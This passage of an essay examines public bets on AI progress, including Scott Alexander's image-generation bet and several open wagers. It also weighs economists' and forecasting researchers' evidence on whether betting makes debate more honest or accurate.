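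The proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months later would have made it very hard for Litt to keep claiming he would win. The proof is in number theory and matters more than almost anything the *Annals* published in 2025. Still, a judge who insisted on autonomous work could have rejected it because Alpöge guided the AI. Litt conceded based on a forecast of what AI would soon do. That is sensible between two people who trust each other, but a forecast is weaker evidence than a paper he had read and approved.

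### The image bet that Alexander won twice

Scott Alexander's bet on image generators had simpler criteria but caused much more trouble. In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw the right objects but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander thought better models would soon fix this, while Vitor, one of his readers, thought fixing it required a real understanding of the world. They bet $100.

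Alexander later gave the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available model five prompts and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". The prompts asked for:

1. a library scene in stained glass, showing a woman and, on her shoulder, a raven that holds a key in its mouth
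2. an oil painting set in a factory, where a man is "looking at a cat wearing a top hat"
3. digital art of a desert, crossed by a child on a llama whose tail has a bell on it
4. a 3D render of outer space, where an astronaut holds a fox that has lipstick on
5. pixel art showing the inside of a cathedral, where a farmer holds a red basketball.

If the two men disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

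Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had passed on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, but many readers did not. Surge AI, which employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of them to grade the pictures. Most agreed about the cat, and they split evenly over whether the llama had a bell on its tail. None of them thought the robot looked like a farmer or stood in a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Alexander retracted his claim and apologised to Vitor in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 245*.

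The bet required images to be correct in "every particular", but someone still had to decide whether a globe near a llama's tail was a bell. The cat prompt was grammatically ambiguous, because either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat. Replacing humans with robots made the farmer harder to recognise, and Alexander gave Imagen the benefit of the doubt. The terms also called for one test in June 2025, with Gwern available to settle disagreements, but Alexander graded the pictures himself in 2022.

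Grades continued to depend on who gave them:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| Autumn 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

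Another reader, in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Imagen 3 four out of five. Forecasters also did badly. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), they put the chance of a win that year at 90%, but no model won.

GPT-4o ended the argument by far exceeding what the bet required. Gwern still had to rule on one small point, and decided that a basketball in a yellowish picture counted as red. Alexander came to think the graders had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some details right by chance.

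In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but called the bet stupid, because the prompts had been public for three years and a company could have trained its model on them. In less than an hour he found half a dozen new descriptions that GPT-4o got wrong, including one with a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. Alexander had himself reported a failure on a more complicated prompt. The bettors could have avoided Marcus's objection by agreeing on a type of prompt in 2022 and having Gwern write the examples in 2025. The 2027 wager does something similar by requiring new films and novels, though judging whether writing is "Pulitzer-calibre" will be far harder than judging whether a ball is red.

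### Bets still open

The oldest bet still open is between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor expects that none will. A machine passes if judges who hold text conversations with it and with people cannot reliably tell which is which. A chatbot that fools ordinary users for five minutes would prove little, because the result depends heavily on how long the judges have and how well they know the weaknesses of AI.

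Caplan has a longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suspects AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay $5,000 if such a change happens by the end of 2044. Caplan is again the judge, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely plausible that one of the listed conditions came true.

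The bet on an AI market crash between Remmelt and a trader named Marcus Abramovitch runs until the end of December 2026 but is effectively decided. Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 that at least two of three conditions would be met: annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, the same below $400 million at Anthropic, or data centre revenue below $8.5 billion in some quarter at Nvidia. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025. By early 2026 both AI companies had passed their thresholds for both years, and Abramovitch has already asked to be paid.

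These criteria did not fit Remmelt's view well. He expected investors to pull out while customers mostly kept their subscriptions, but he and Abramovitch could not agree on a measure of investment, so they used revenue. In the comments under their post, Remmelt lowered his estimate of his chance of winning from 25% to 12.5% within two weeks. This was below his break-even probability of 16.7%, so he no longer expected to gain from the bet, but he stuck to it.

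### Why the early results favour one side

Someone who bets that AI will do something by a deadline can win as soon as it happens, while someone who bets against it normally has to wait for the deadline. Litt's and Helm-Burger's bets both run to 2030, so the only likely way for either to end in 2026 was a win for the person betting on faster progress. Counting only finished bets therefore makes the sceptics look worse than they may turn out to be.

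The bets with Vitor and Tomás B. are better evidence, because their deadlines have passed and the sceptics would have lost both anyway. But two bets are a small sample, and the people who make them are not chosen at random. Barnett, Besiroglu or both took part in four of the agreed bets on AI capabilities, and most of the bettors read the same few blogs and forums. Bettors also choose which disagreements to bet on, and usually pick questions they think they can define.

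The record lacks results that would have favoured each side, because some offers were never accepted. If Musk had taken the 2024 offer, the record would include a clear win for a sceptic. Marcus would probably be losing the 2022 bet if Musk had accepted it, since Metaculus forecasters have put a 97% chance on AI completing more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030.

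## Whether betting improves the debate about AI

Too few bets on AI have ended to show whether betting makes people argue more honestly or more accurately. The argument that it does is older than the current dispute about AI and comes mainly from three George Mason University economists, Robin Hanson, Alex Tabarrok and Bryan Caplan.

### The economists' case

*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) complained that academics get ahead by telling a good story rather than by being right. Hanson wanted people to bet on how scientific controversies would end, in a market whose odds would serve as the public measure of expert opinion. One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists took it seriously. Wegener could have offered a token bet at 1:4, implying that his theory had at least a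 20% chance of vindication. Geologists who called it impossible would have had to bet against him or accept that estimate.

The title of Tabarrok (2012), *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, became a slogan for the idea that betting improves debate. He later explained in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that he meant both that people who talk nonsense tend to lose their bets and that the prospect of losing makes people think harder before they talk. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013), defended bets as a very good way to discover what people really think and who is right.

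The argument that betting improves the debate rests on three premises: a stake discourages people from claiming things they don't believe, agreeing on terms makes a vague claim testable, and a settled bet changes minds.

### Whether a stake makes people more honest

American surveys offer a way to test this, because Democrats and Republicans often disagree even about official statistics. In 1988, after unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% in eight years, only about 30% of strong Democrats said it had improved, against more than 80% of strong Republicans. The Democrats may have believed their answer, or they may not have wanted to give a Republican president credit.

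Two groups of researchers tried to find out by paying people for correct answers. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers, and for answering "don't know", sharply narrowed the gap between the parties' answers. In one experiment, the only incentive was a better chance of winning an Amazon gift card. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) took the narrower gap as evidence that partisans don't believe what they tell pollsters.

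*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports similar experiments in two national surveys, which 618 people completed in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person answered five questions on topics such as the federal debt, with a time limit to stop them looking up the answers. The researchers measured bias as the share of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's party minus the share that erred against it. This bias was 11.5 percentage points without payment and 6.1 points when correct answers earned $1 or $2.

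In 2008 they also tried a free alternative, a message telling people that it was "really important" to answer accurately. Bias was 3.4 points with the message, 3.8 with payment and 9.9 with neither. So a small payment seems to make people's answers less partisan, as Tabarrok would expect, but asking them to be accurate may work about as well.

Unlike Marcus and Brundage, these respondents were anonymous, and the answers to their questions already existed in government records. The incentives had no effect on people who knew little about politics, presumably because they had no better answer to give. A stake might get Brundage to give his real estimate for 2027, but it can't make that estimate accurate.

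In forecasting research too, money has mattered less than the slogan suggests. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared two websites' prices for 208 American football games. Traders risked their own money on one site and used play money on the other, where those who had the most could exchange it for small prizes. On the real-money site, the average price gave favourites a 65.1% chance of winning, and they won 65.9% of their games. The play-money figures were 65.6% and 66.8%, and no measure of accuracy showed a clear difference between the sites. The researchers suggested that real money may encourage traders to do more research but also gives influence to people who are merely rich, whereas traders can get rich in play money only by forecasting well.

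*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), a newer comparison by one of the same researchers, reaches a similar conclusion. It covers twelve years of play-money trading on 1,141 questions. Because it is Hypermind's own report and the three sites rarely list identical questions, it supports only a claim of rough parity with the two big real-money markets.

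Trading may not even be necessary. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), the psychologist Pavel Atanasov and his colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a market or to a "prediction poll", where they stated probabilities and were scored on accuracy. Over two seasons and 261 geopolitical events, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. The polls were more accurate than the market once forecasters worked in teams and the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10–20% in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, though he acknowledged that a market with thousands of traders and serious money might do better.

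All these studies pool many people's judgements over many questions, so individual mistakes partly cancel out. This does not happen in a single bet between two people, and none of the studies can show whether betting made Marcus or Brundage think more carefully.

The stakes may also be too small to matter beside the value of the publicity. Hanson described how the astrophysicist Piers Corbyn bet on the weather to draw attention to his unorthodox theory of long-term weather cycles. The bookmaker William Hill also took the bets for publicity, and lost most of them. Similarly, an AI executive whose forecasts help to raise billions of dollars can afford to lose a few thousand. Hanson answered that people should feel free to ask whether someone's bets are in proportion to their wealth "and the fuss they are making". By that standard, Marcus's $2,000 looks modest given how much he has written about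 AI.

A bettor can also hedge. The economist Noah Smith once arranged his bets so that he could not lose, which meant nobody could infer his beliefs from them. Somebody who owns a lot of Nvidia shares might bet against AI progress as insurance. Tabarrok replied that most bets are too unusual to offset elsewhere. This is true of the 2027 wager, since no share price depends on whether AI can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

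Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, had a different worry, that if scholars felt obliged to bet, the obligation would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan, in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, answered that the tax would fall on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. But it would also fall on people who have no time to negotiate. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, wrote that he was already "bombarded" with challenges to his claims and that someone as well known as Cowen must find it exhausting. A silence like Musk's could have the same innocent explanation, so not every refusal to bet should be treated as an admission.

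### What bargaining does to a claim

Without an opponent, people can leave their forecasts vague and grade them generously. Marcus made seven predictions for 2024 and gave himself seven out of seven. He then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka gave him 3.25, though he thought four or even five would not be crazy.

Much of the difference came from wording. One prediction was "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". Habryka marked it false because 2024 had brought reasoning models such as o3, which he considered a huge advance. Marcus objected that he had named GPT-5 as the measure, and it had not appeared. Another prediction, "modest lasting corporate adoption", could mean that adoption would be modest and lasting, or only that little of it would last. Anyone betting against Marcus would have asked which he meant before putting money down.

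A careful forecaster can achieve some of this precision alone. Planned Obsolescence published its ten predictions for 2026 in pairs, each with a task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one at about 20%. The author scored them publicly in August. The author had already announced that AI could produce a mathematics paper fit for a top journal, but changed the verdict to ambiguous after readers replied that AI could not explain its results well enough to write one. Readers therefore did part of an opponent's work, but too late to improve the prediction's wording.

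Both sides must also agree on the wording, so a bet can end up testing something other than the claim that started the argument. Remmelt expected investors to desert AI but had to bet on company revenue instead, and critics thought the 2027 terms were far too easy for Marcus. Hanson defended betting by arguing that any system for rewarding accuracy needs somebody to judge quality, so subjects that are hard to bet on are also hard for peer reviewers. That is fair, but reviewers at least judge the claim an author made, while bettors often have to settle for a substitute.

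With AI, the choice of substitute also favours those betting on progress. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify, "which also makes them disproportionately easier for AI systems". Bettors look for tasks with a clear measure of success, and developers can train a model on any such task by trial and error. Sceptics who insist on precise terms may therefore be choosing the tasks on which they are most likely to lose. Their losses on test scores are weaker evidence about jobs that nobody can define as precisely.

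### Whether a settled bet changes minds

The best-known bet in this literature changed very little. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over the next ten years, and Simon won. Hanson (1995), in *Could Gambling Save Science?*, reported that Ehrlich did not change his predictions and would not bet again. Newspaper editorials challenged Simon to bet on something more meaningful, but the papers wouldn't print his letters accepting the challenge. Corbyn won 80% of his weather bets over six months, at about 25 bets a month, but Britain's official forecasters still declined to make even a token bet with him.

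People who bet on AI have changed their views more than that. Barnett brought forward his median date for transformative AI by 23 years, and Litt conceded years before his deadline. Both were researchers who volunteered and explained their reasoning at length, so they might have changed their minds even without a bet.

The more the two sides' expectations of a bet differ, the more its result should change an onlooker's mind. Suppose an onlooker to the 2027 wager thinks Marcus's and Brundage's views of AI are equally likely to be right, and that Marcus has a 95% chance of winning if his own view is right. If Marcus has only a 9% chance when Brundage's view is right, a win for Marcus should raise the onlooker's confidence in Marcus's view from 50% to 91%. But if the terms are so strict that Marcus would have a 70% chance even if Brundage were right, the same win should raise it only to 58%.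 A win for Brundage would be strong evidence for his view in either case.

Caplan tries to make losing easier with a "Bettor's Oath", in which he promises not to shame anyone he beats, because he thinks a losing bettor has more honour than people who never bet. The oath probably makes losers more willing to concede. But when the stakes are small, bettors mostly risk embarrassment, so reducing it also makes bets less effective at discouraging careless claims.

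### When winnings lose their value

Some of the people with the strongest views about AI have little reason to bet, because money would be worth less to them if they won. Someone who predicts that AI will make everyone rich would have much less use for a few thousand dollars if that happened, and someone who predicts that AI will kill everyone would not be alive to collect.

Suppose the winnings are worth only a fraction *v* of their face value to the winner, while a loss costs the full amount. The break-even probability is then the bettor's own stake divided by the sum of that stake and *v* times the opponent's stake. The table gives this probability for equal stakes and for a bettor who, like Brundage, risks ten times as much as the opponent.

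| Value of winnings to the winner | Break-even at equal stakes | Break-even when risking ten times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full value | 50% | 91% |
| Half | 67% | 95% |
| A quarter | 80% | 98% |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |

A person who thinks transformative AI is 70% likely should turn down an even-odds bet that it will arrive if the winnings would then be worth only a quarter of their face value. Other people may mistake the refusal for a lack of conviction.

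Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to wipe out humanity, solved this by having the optimist pay first. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky can spend the $100 before any such catastrophe.

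The deal works like a loan that the borrower has to repay only if the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks the chance of doom is above 50%. If money can earn 2% a year above inflation, the $200 he would owe in thirteen years is worth about $155 today, and the threshold falls to about 35%. At 5.5% he would break even with no risk of doom, which is why Caplan called the deal mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

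Yudkowsky's motive makes the bet even harder to interpret. At his request, Caplan announced that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to that end.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) repeated the arrangement with Greg Colbourn, paying him $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 at the start of 2030. Repayment is due in under four years, so at the same 2% rate Colbourn needs to put the chance of doom at about 46% or more. Caplan thought this was a much better deal for him than the first bet, but pointed out that people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI has advanced so quickly since 2017.

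Paying in advance requires the optimist to trust someone who expects to die to keep enough money to repay the debt. A pessimist who sets the repayment aside gets little benefit from having the money early. These problems hardly matter for $250, but Colbourn has also taken €10,000 in a bet that runs to the end of 2027, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He wanted a sum large enough to show that he was serious, and offered to go up to $250,000. But when he discussed further bets of around €10,000 with others, he found it difficult to guarantee that he would pay if he lost.

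### Scored forecasts and structured disagreement

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events and are scored on the results. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes one that an American intelligence research agency ran, with more than 200 questions on subjects from oil prices to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. The tournament used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Brundage loses, a forecaster who gave him a 91% chance of winning would score 0.83, one who gave him 50% would score 0.25, and one who gave him 17% would score 0.03.

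If Marcus and Brundage had each published a probability for each of the ten tasks, readers would get ten pairs of scores instead of one verdict, and would know what Marcus believes. Even ten tasks are rather few, since Atanasov found that it took about twenty questions to learn how skilled a forecaster was. Betting records are noisier still, because one large bet can account for much of a trader's gains or losses (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, *Crowd Prediction Systems*, 2024).

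Asking for probabilities can also reveal information that bets miss. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining market prices with traders' stated beliefs gave better forecasts than the prices alone.

Tournaments are worse than bets at holding a particular person to a particular claim, because the organisers choose the questions and a public figure can stay away. A bet between two named people for a sum of money is also easy to report, whereas few people will read a table of Brier scores.

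In his 2012 post, Tabarrok proposed a hybrid of the two, in which a blind trust would bet part of election forecaster Nate Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which side only after the election. If the trust bets at the odds Silver has published, he can't gain by misstating them, because he doesn't know which side he will be on. He would only expose himself to bigger swings in pay. An AI forecaster who agreed to this would have to publish a real estimate, whereas Marcus only had to decide that 10:1 odds were good enough.

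Opposed experts can also try to work out why they disagree. Hanson mentions "science courts", in which each side of a technical dispute cross-examines the other and the proceedings record what they agree on. Something similar happened on a small scale when Litt's concerns led Ernest Davis to rewrite the formalisation task as a test on 20 papers. That conversation improved the task before anybody had won or lost, and it could have happened without a stake. But experts can keep refining a disagreement for years without settling it, whereas Marcus and Brundage have to accept a verdict on what AI can do by the end of 2027.
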